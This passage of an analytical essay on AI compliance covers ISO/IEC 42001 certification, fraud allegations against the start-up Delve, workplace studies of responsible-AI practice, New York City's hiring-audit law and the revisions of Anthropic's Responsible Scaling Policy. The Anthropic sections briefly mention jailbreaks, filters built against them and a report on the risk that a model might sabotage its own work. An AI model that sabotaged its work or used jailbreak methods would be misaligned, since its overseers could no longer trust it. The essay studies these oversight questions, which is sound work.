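The draft also requires the audit team to understand the kind of AI involved, such as image recognition or language processing, and how the client uses it, such as for fraud detection or health care. The certifier can combine auditors with different expertise, so no single auditor needs to know everything. Certifiers must also carry insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' revenue. A note explains that the cover is for damage from breaches of organizational duties under the standard and "is not product liability", so the insurance requirement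 also distinguishes between managing AI and making it safe.

The length of an audit depends first on headcount. NSAI starts from the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts the audit time by percentages for regulated industries, complex or sensitive systems, and reliance on suppliers. Headcount is a natural starting point for examining an organization but a poor guide to what its AI can do, since five engineers can run a system that makes decisions about millions of people. The adjustments only partly correct for this, unless they are large enough to make a small company's audit a long one.

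Under these rules, the client still requests a quotation, chooses a certifier and pays it. Polluting plants in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors before the reform that made those auditors honest. Accreditation supplies part of what Gujarat lacked, a check on the auditors. The *Sanctions* page of UKAS, the British accreditation body, lists two certification bodies suspended between April and June 2026 but does not identify either as working on AI. In the United States, ANAB lists the reason as "voluntary" or "financial" for all seven suspensions of management system certifiers dated from October 2022 to October 2025. A certifier in trouble may prefer to request its own suspension, so the list can't show how often poor audits were the cause.

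### The Delve case

In 2026, accusations against the compliance start-up Delve raised the question of what happens when neither the customer nor the auditor has much reason to look closely. The accusations mainly concern SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates for information security, not ISO/IEC 42001. They are relevant here because both ISO standards depend on the same kind of certifiers and accreditors, and Delve sells help with both.

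The anonymous former Delve customers who write as DeepDelver say they became suspicious because they had so little to do. By their account, the platform offered finished policies, ten standard risks, three invented security incidents and the minutes of board meetings that never took place, and a client could accept each with a click. One policy described central management of employees' devices, but the actual process was to take screenshots of laptop settings. A public "trust page" listed security measures before the company had done any work. It still listed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, after the company had run only an automated scan.

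The most serious allegation is that the audits were not independent. DeepDelver claims that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence, and that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months went through one of two audit firms, which signed what they received. If this is true, Delve both prepared the evidence and judged it. Banning certifiers from consulting, as ISO/IEC 42006 does, would not by itself prevent this, because the adviser and the auditor are formally separate firms.

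The price the group describes resembles those in Gujarat, where plants paid less for an audit than an honest one cost. The group says Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped to $6,000 when the customer threatened to go elsewhere, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. It is hard to see how software could lower the cost of compliance that far.

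Delve denies all this. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports the company's response that independent auditors issue the opinions and that Delve gives clients templates. In a video on April 3, its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" and a cyberattack by a malicious actor, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). They said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

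The allegations against Delve remain largely unproven. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its public directory, a move one of the founders described as "parting ways". An investor can drop a company for many reasons, so the removal is not evidence of fraud. The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, reported accusations and denials on April 9 but no ruling by a court, regulator or accreditation body. DeepDelver published detailed evidence mainly about SOC 2, so the claims about ISO 27001 are less well supported.

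The accounting profession has since tightened its checks on SOC 2 work, without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new guidance from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which oversees a program in which accounting firms review one another's work. An institute official said that some firms were relying too heavily on outside compliance platforms. Under the guidance, one file is often not enough, and reviewers who see warning signs, such as an audit finished implausibly fast, should compare several, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work doesn't meet professional standards. The institute's staff planned to contact the leaders of such reviews early, starting June 1.

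This guidance also offers a way to judge Delve's defense. Two clients can reasonably share a template for describing passwords or backups, but not a risk assessment or testing plan, because those are supposed to reflect each client's own business. A forged or copied file may look sound until someone compares it with another client's. Accreditors could make the same comparison for ISO/IEC 42001, using several companies' impact assessments.

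### What a careful company can gain

Most of the case for the standard rests on what it does inside a company, rather than what the certificate tells outsiders. Companies often don't know what AI they are running. The dataaicontinuum essay mentions a large Australian enterprise that found three unregistered AI systems in use, because the teams responsible thought existing approvals covered them. A company has to find out what it has before it can define a scope or assess its risks, and an unlisted system gets no review. For a company starting from nothing, a simple inventory may do more good than a refined test of the one model everybody already worries about.

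The standard also requires managers to assign responsibilities, and auditors can ask to see who holds them. This should help with the divided authority that worried Frimpong. It doesn't guarantee the responsible person a veto, but an employee named as responsible for a risk is more likely to ask for one.

Certification then gives the company a deadline. The general rules for certifiers require a client to correct any major failure to meet the standard before it receives a certificate, and to present an acceptable plan for correcting minor ones. An engineer who has asked for better monitoring for a year may get it a month before the audit, because the company could lose sales without the certificate. The yearly visits make it harder to drop the monitoring afterward. As NSAI points out, companies can also combine the work with audits for ISO 27001 and other management systems. This eases the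 overload a separate AI program would cause.

These benefits are plausible, but they are weaker when a company can choose which AI systems its certificate covers. The software company at the start of this section could meet every requirement for its chatbot and never examine the tool that ranks its applicants. Its auditors would have no reason to object, and its certificate would be accurate, because the tool would be outside the certificate's scope.

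No known study links ISO/IEC 42001 certification to fewer AI incidents. On their websites, certifiers promise better risk management and more customer trust, but BSI and NSAI give no figures on harm. The standard is new, few companies have held a certificate for a full three-year cycle, and there is no agreed way to count AI incidents across companies. Results for ISO 14001 suggest that the benefit depended on how carefully a facility implemented the standard, so there is reason to expect large differences among companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

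A useful study would compare companies that obtained certificates early with similar ones that had applied and were still waiting, since both groups wanted to be certified. It would also have to count incidents without relying on the companies' own records, because better monitoring finds more failures. A newly certified company might report more incidents even as its customers suffered fewer.

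## What do the first studies of AI compliance at work find?

Most of what researchers know about AI compliance inside companies comes from asking employees. Their answers show whether and how policies become part of daily work, but seldom whether anyone was safer as a result. Researchers have had another kind of evidence since July 2023, when New York City began requiring employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software. Outsiders can look for those audits and read them.

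### What 161 studies found

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of "responsible AI", a broad label for work on fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and similar concerns. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The search ended in August 2025. They included only studies that gathered evidence from people working in industry, and excluded papers that only presented a new tool.

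Companies appear to do more to check their AI systems than they used to. In studies from before about 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness as part of their job, and those who tested for it often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Studies published since 2023 describe set procedures for fairness tests, specialists who run them, and internal policies with mandatory checklists and audits. For some employees, good documentation now counts toward their performance targets.

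Part of this progress may come from a change in whom researchers interviewed. Once companies had created specialist jobs, researchers could recruit specialists, who know more about the subject. In one study in the review, Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that people around them had come to treat AI ethics as more important. That is good evidence that attitudes changed, but it doesn't show that their products improved.

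More than 120 of the papers found that even people assigned to this work often lacked the training for it. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that a model was fair. In another, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other details. More than 100 papers found that the available guidelines and tools were too general to use on a particular product.

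More than 120 papers also reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than building and releasing AI. Reviewers had to work to product teams' schedules, and some managed only a superficial check for bias. Start-ups had the most trouble. Security chiefs make similar complaints about overlapping regulations, but these reviewers are short of time mainly because of the next product launch, so cutting the number of rules would not necessarily give them more.

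Deng and colleagues warn that the new roles and committees could turn into symbolic compliance if they don't affect decisions about products. They compare the risk to what Edelman found in employment law, and think something similar "may already be emerging" in AI. In several of the studies, practitioners feared that a lack of time and staff was turning their reviews into box-ticking. Deng and colleagues would prefer regulators to make a company justify its trade-offs and show what it did about each risk it found, rather than fill in a rigid template. But they also report that regulation, sometimes even the prospect of it, is one of the best arguments employees have for getting money and staff, so a rule that creates a lot of paperwork may also fund the first person able to do the work properly.

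The literature review describes these problems better than it measures them. Of the studies it covers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can explain why a workplace review was rushed, but not how many reviews are rushed or how many faults they miss. A complaint that appears in three quarters of the papers does not necessarily occur in three quarters of companies. Only nine papers included participants from Asia, and few looked at generative AI or at the developers of the most capable models. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that met the inclusion criteria, so they were partly summarizing their own findings.

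### Who is in charge, and who tests?

According to the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, larger companies increasingly assign AI governance to a steering committee or a board with members from several departments. There is a separate dispute over which department should own AI safety, and people who build products may disagree with the assignment shown on the organization chart.

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) studied product managers, who set a software team's priorities and prepare its products for release. In earlier research, engineers and ethics specialists had described product managers as the gatekeepers who decide whether to act on an ethical concern. Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada.

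The managers saw their role as upholding standards set by more senior people, not as gatekeeping, and some assumed that another team had already dealt with the risks. One, whom the study calls Peter, said that a product goes through many teams and "so much bureaucracy" before release, and that he trusted his colleagues had approved the tool as responsible. If engineers leave the decision to product managers, and product managers leave it to their superiors, a company can have many reviewers without anyone making the decision. Frimpong predicted this kind of divided authority, although nothing in the study suggests that regulation caused it.

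Pay and promotion pulled the other way. Interviewees said that companies rewarded them for releasing products, so a manager who delayed a release to test it for bias could lose a promotion. In the survey, people most often reported the practices that they could carry out alone:

| Practice | Share of respondents | What it usually requires |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% | One person's effort |
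| Taking training in responsible AI | 42.6% | Support from the organization |
| Asking about a model's data or limitations | 38.3% | One person's effort |
| Making data or models more transparent, for example by documenting them | 30.7% | One person's effort |
| Using methods that explain a model's output | 30.4% | Support from the organization |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% | Support from the organization |
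| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% | Support from the organization |
| Attacking the system to find its weaknesses | 14.2% | Support from the organization |
| None of these | 19.8% | |

Training is the exception, since it needs the organization's support and is still common. It is also the easiest of these practices to record.

The figures for audits and deliberate attacks come closest to showing how many companies test whether their AI policies work, but they probably overstate the number. A company could audit its chatbot for wrong answers without ever checking whether employees obey its rule against pasting customers' data into the chatbot. The 25.4% figure is also not the share of companies that run audits, because respondents were describing their own work or their team's.

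People who reported a company policy on generative AI, a set of principles or committed leaders were more likely to report every practice on the list. Clear incentives mattered for most practices, but had no statistically significant link with protecting privacy or with transparency. Smith and colleagues describe some practices as "up to fourteen times more likely" under favorable conditions, but that figure is a ratio of odds. If 5% of people at companies without a policy attack their systems to find weaknesses, the odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 14.4 gives a share of about 43%, which is between eight and nine times the original share. The difference is still large, but the policy may not have caused it. A cautious company may both write a policy and test its systems, and an employee who pays attention to such things is more likely to know about both.

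The survey has the usual weaknesses of its kind. People volunteered through a website that paid them $4, they reported their own good behavior, and nearly a quarter of them worked in product marketing. Google funded the research. The answers to a question about obstacles to using AI responsibly also appear inconsistent, since 76.6% chose a lack of clarity about what responsibility means and 27.4% chose "none". Those shares add up to 104%, so either some people gave contradictory answers or the published table contains an error.

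Larger surveys don't remove these difficulties. Deng and colleagues cite a survey by Bughin (2024) of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, who said their companies struggled to put published guidelines into practice. Executives can say what policies a company has, but they may know little about whether a reviewer opens the files. The most reliable survey would ask both the executive and the reviewer at the same company and check their answers against the company's records.

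### Engineers read the AI Act

Product managers in Smith and colleagues' study often didn't know what was expected of them. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) tried to reduce this uncertainty at a start-up that makes AI for industrial workplaces. Jarvers was both a researcher and the company's AI governance officer. The company already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its products did not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future products did.

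Jarvers condensed the parts of the Act that matter most to developers into 14 requirements. In November 2025, seven engineers and developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes comparing these with their current work, suggesting actions, and charting each one by its impact and the effort it would take.

Some requirements matched what the team already wanted to do. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the engineers wanted a better way to trace errors that customers reported. Two developers installed a logging tool in about 32 hours of work, and it proved useful almost immediately. Other requirements involved little more than documenting what the company already did. For instance, people must know when they are dealing with an AI, and the company's chatbot already made this clear through its name, icon and opening message. Checking and recording this took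 two hours.

The team found technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management much less useful. It placed all three in a part of the chart it called the "Money Pit", for high effort and low impact. Jarvers and three developers spent about eight hours on diagrams of the system's architecture, and the developers judged the benefit beyond compliance "negligible". The company also could not be sure its documentation would fit the simpler form that the Act promises small companies, because the European Commission had not published that form 20 months after the law's enactment.

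Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos concluded that engineers take a requirement seriously when it helps users or themselves, and treat it as box-ticking when it seems to serve only auditors. This is plausible, but engineers can misjudge what a record is for. The new logging tool identifies which customer organization used the system, but not which person. For certain high-risk systems, the Act requires a record of the people who verified a result. This record would hardly help an engineer find a software fault, but an investigator would need it to find out who approved a harmful decision.

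The team also considered human oversight largely built into the product already and planned to document it with screenshots and diagrams. The study reports no test of whether users notice the AI's mistakes. An existing practice can formally meet a requirement and still fail as the ICO described, when a reviewer only glances at the cases the AI has marked for rejection.

The company's engineers seem to have worked largely without the process it was certified for, though the certifier may have been right that the process was sound. Before the workshop, AI governance existed mainly in Jarvers's head and in documents that his colleagues rarely used. One action that came out of the workshop was to tell the team about the company's ISO/IEC 42001 risk management.

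Afterward, one participant saw governance "less like a necessary evil", and another had not realized how much the team had in common with the law. Seven of the eight still agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. The survey asked for their names, and the colleague who had organized the workshop would read the answers, so some of the enthusiasm may have been politeness. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed three of the actions for eight weeks, but that is too short to know whether the new habits will last.

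### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people for jobs in New York City. An independent auditor must check the tool for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

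The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though other discrimination laws would still apply. The law's supporters expected publicity to help applicants avoid biased tools and push employers toward fairer ones.

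Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using the same software can have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. An employer whose managers glance at low scores before rejecting candidates could say the managers decide, and conclude that it needs no audit.

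For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the audits in late 2023 as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weaker evidence about employers of cleaners or warehouse workers.

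A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may have posted the audit where the students didn't find it. It may also be breaking the law, either because it has never heard of the law or to hide a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits. The share that met the duty to publish could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if all 267 used tools that the law covers, to 100%, if only those 14 did.

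Wright and colleagues contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them. Some employers do appear to be hiding audits. In interviews for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post it, as Wright and colleagues report. An employer that posts a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and losing such a case could cost far more than the city's penalties. The employers with the lowest ratios, whose results the public most needs to see, therefore have the strongest reason not to post them.

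### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to November 2024. They found 116, many of them in the same reports, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted any. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8, the usual American rule-of-thumb threshold. Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. The two results are closer than they look, because each audit reports ratios for many groups and Gerchick and colleagues counted an audit if any one of its ratios was low.

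Even a good ratio may mean little if many applicants did not state their race or sex. At least some of this information was missing from 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference it could make. If *s* of the *n* known applicants in a group were selected, and *x* applicants gave no information, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

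Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, it selected 40 of 150 women and the ratio falls to 0.53. If all 50 were women it selected, the ratio rises to 1.2. Under extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. The share was 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others. These figures show that some of the audits cannot rule out a ratio below 0.8, but they do not estimate how many tools are biased.

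The law also allowed other weaknesses. Employers that use the same tool may pool their data, so a company can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. The median is also a poor guide if an employer interviews only the top 5% of scorers, because women could score as well as men around the middle and still be almost absent from the top.

Auditors may use test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. An audit of random scores is a checkbox exercise, because it cannot reveal whether the tool is biased and nothing about the tool could change the result.

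### A regulator that found one problem

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Wright and colleagues report that it relied on complaints and that they knew of none when they published their study. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool if nobody has told them an employer used it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. The department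 had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

The word "potential" matters because the comptroller's staff faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. Still, a gap of 17 to 1 is hard to explain by honest disagreement alone. DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised improvements.

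The law did change what some employers do, though not always as its supporters intended. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Avoiding the tools protects applicants if the tools were more biased than the people who replaced them, but nobody knows whether they were, because the law doesn't require audits of human recruiters.

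New York's experience is strong evidence against letting companies decide whether an audit law covers them and relying on complaints to enforce it, but much weaker evidence against audit laws in general. In Gujarat, pollution fell after a reform that assigned the auditors, rechecked their work and gave the regulator reports it could act on. New York tried none of these measures.

Researchers also can't tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. The New York City Council has since ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026). To isolate the effect of the audits, researchers would need to know whom employers interviewed before and after July 2023, in New York and in similar cities without such a law. They would also need records from the employers that posted nothing.

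## Have frontier safety frameworks changed what AI companies do?

New York's audit law let employers decide whether it covered them. The first frontier safety frameworks left even more to the companies, since each AI developer wrote its own rules, ran its own tests and judged the results. The frameworks still had some effect. Anthropic built protections it would probably have neglected without a written policy. But it also dropped its general promise to pause, before that promise could force a long halt. When Anthropic and OpenAI did slow down in 2026, their frameworks seem to have been at most part of the reason.

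### A threshold, a test, a safeguard and a delay

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says the policy is based on "if-then commitments", each of which requires a protection if a model has a particular dangerous ability. The current threshold for biological weapons is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic tests its models for this ability and, if it can't rule it out, adds stricter safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned).

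The last step is the delay. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. If the test could not lead to a delay, it would be a checkbox exercise.

Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, planning to specify them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

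The scheme depends on tests that can show which side of a threshold a model is on, and these turned out to be hard to design. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

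Even the simple parts of the policy were hard to follow exactly. Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and designed the tests in one area without the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses made its models meaningfully more dangerous. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter schedule had made teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. This is a plausible small case of compliance overload, but a company that wanted an easier rule could have given the same explanation.

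### What the policy got done inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky has given the most detailed account of the policy's effects. He worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 mainly to work on its policy, and led the work on the third version. When he published his account in February 2026, he was defending a rewrite he had wanted for about a year. But he had seen many of the decisions first-hand, and some of what he reports is unflattering to Anthropic.

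Karnofsky is most confident about jailbreaks, the tricks people use to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The policy required Anthropic to resist jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, which is largely why its researchers prioritized a new kind of filter called Constitutional Classifiers. Engineers had to build the filter into the products and keep its running costs low. Other employees had to deal with customers whose harmless questions it blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling access to Claude ran the same filter. These people reported to different managers and had other priorities. He believes that without a public goal and an officer responsible for it, some of them would have done their part and others wouldn't, leaving the models poorly protected.

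He calls this a forcing function, a commitment that makes an organization do work it would otherwise put off. The effect continued after Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and published a report on them. When someone proposed changing a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. The published commitment gave employees a standard to hold the company to, much as the essay on aspirational talk predicted.

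Some other companies, with frameworks of their own, also built filters against biological weapons. Anthropic counts this as a success for its policy, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar ones within months. But the other companies' filters could also mean that Anthropic would have built some filter without its policy. Karnofsky's evidence is better on how thoroughly Anthropic did the work than on whether it would have done any. He is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

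Karnofsky found that the policy had a mixed effect on Anthropic's security. It led the company to build up its security work faster, but also concentrated that work on a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave the company's systems. These limits make it slow to steal a very large file of weights. He worries that Anthropic neglected more routine protections as a result. Employees also disagreed about what the standard demanded. Some thought it required stopping a skilled engineer with authorized access from stealing the weights, and others thought it was much easier to meet.

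The higher safety levels worked worst. Staff generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this within about two years except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be the same. Teams could either try measures that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope the requirement came late. Everyone knew that declaring a threshold crossed could do the company great damage, and Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable decision.

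He also describes two risks familiar from other compliance work. The people who carry out a safety policy are often those who care most about safety, so a badly chosen requirement takes time from the employees who could use it best. Staff who consider a requirement unreasonable may also work hard to meet its exact wording while ignoring its purpose. He gives no figures for the time lost, so his account is the same kind of evidence as the security chiefs' complaints to the White House, but he wanted the policy to succeed.

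### How a harsh penalty can bias a test

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the pressure grows with the penalty. Suppose a company expects to lose $10 billion if it releases a dangerous model without stronger safeguards. If *p* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold and *C* is the cost of the response the policy requires, admitting the crossing is worthwhile for the company only when

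*p* × $10 billion > *C*.

If the required response is a filter that costs $500 million, the company gains by admitting that its model has crossed the threshold whenever *p* is above 5%. If the required response is a year's pause that costs $6 billion, it gains only when *p* is above 60%. A company that puts *p* at 30% would install the filter, but if it had to pause instead, it would have a reason to look for arguments that its model is still below the threshold.

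Karnofsky concluded that companies should set ambitious but achievable goals, but the same numbers also support the opposite conclusion. If a disaster would cost the public $100 billion, a $6 billion pause is worth it once *p*, the probability of disaster, exceeds 6%. A binding commitment is supposed to make the company weigh the public's losses as well as its own. A softer policy gives that up in return for more honest testing.

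Anthropic's published reasons for the rewrite overlap with Karnofsky's. The company cited the ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements it could not meet alone. To support the last reason, it quoted a report from the research organization RAND that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent. It also argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

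### What version 3 replaced, and what it added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of every revision. The main changes were:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, with a commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A general case that a model is far enough from a threshold, in place of tests specified in advance; longer intervals between tests |
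| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programs; two thresholds for AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No duty under ASL-3 to stop theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general commitment to pause; public goals and risk reports instead |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A reworded threshold for AI research; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
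| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A reworded threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Another rewording of the threshold for AI research; fewer employees who must receive the fully unredacted reports |

Version 3.4 seems to have remained in force into November. On November 12, the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was a risk report from August.

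Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding safeguards are now mostly recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" them alone. It still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Both promises depend on information about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

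The policy also gained two public documents. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets goals and grades itself on them. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, it assesses the danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. Anthropic previously had to argue that it met a fixed standard, but it can now report that the risk is high, and Karnofsky expected this to make honesty easier. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

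Anthropic also promises to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The review could therefore detect policy-practice decoupling, but not a case where Anthropic follows its procedures and its models are still dangerous. Outside experts who review the Risk Reports are supposed to catch that second problem, but Anthropic has to arrange such a review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

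The early results on the Roadmap are good but limited. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a January 1, 2027 deadline for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting them. It stated only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. This was useful work on a hard problem, but Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and announced the result. Members of Responsible Care also chose their own targets and graded their own progress, and pollution from the average member did not fall as a result.

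### Was it ever a commitment?

Critics of the rewrite answer that if a company can revise a commitment when it becomes inconvenient, it never made one. They say the promise to pause mattered only if keeping it would hurt the company, and that Anthropic withdrew it as that situation approached. They also object that flexible goals invite motivated reasoning, because a company that wants to release a model can usually find a respectable argument that its safeguards are good enough.

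Karnofsky concedes much of the first point. He doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he regrets that Anthropic let people think otherwise. The original idea included an escape clause for a developer whose rivals rushed ahead. He denies that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, pointing out that this revision took a year of effort. On motivated reasoning, he expects outsiders to compare companies' actual reports and to press companies with weaker reports to improve.

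The record before version 3 supports both sides. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards when it could no longer rule out that its model was dangerous, though it could not show that it was. A company intent on avoiding its own rules would have waited for proof. Nine months later, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk had been high.

In the same month, however, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people having an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. That may be correct, but the company narrowed the requirement just as it had to start meeting it, as the critics would predict.

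The timing of version 3 is similarly awkward. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3. Anthropic did not rely on its judgment alone, however, and also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, much like the report that crossing the threshold would have required.

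### A threshold that Anthropic rewrote and then met

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the best test of the two arguments, because the company reworded it twice in 2026 and then declared it met. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up the development of better AI, which could leave too little time to deal with all the other dangers. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and this faster progress is plausibly due to automation and seems likely to accelerate further.

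Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold would be an 81-fold gain in a year. For comparison, Anthropic must also estimate how fast it would have advanced without AI, which nobody can observe.

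In the July revision, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research a great deal but other factors slowed it by the same amount. Its reason was that a steady overall trend makes a runaway acceleration less likely. The argument is reasonable, but the change makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made the change one week before the date that its next Risk Report covered.

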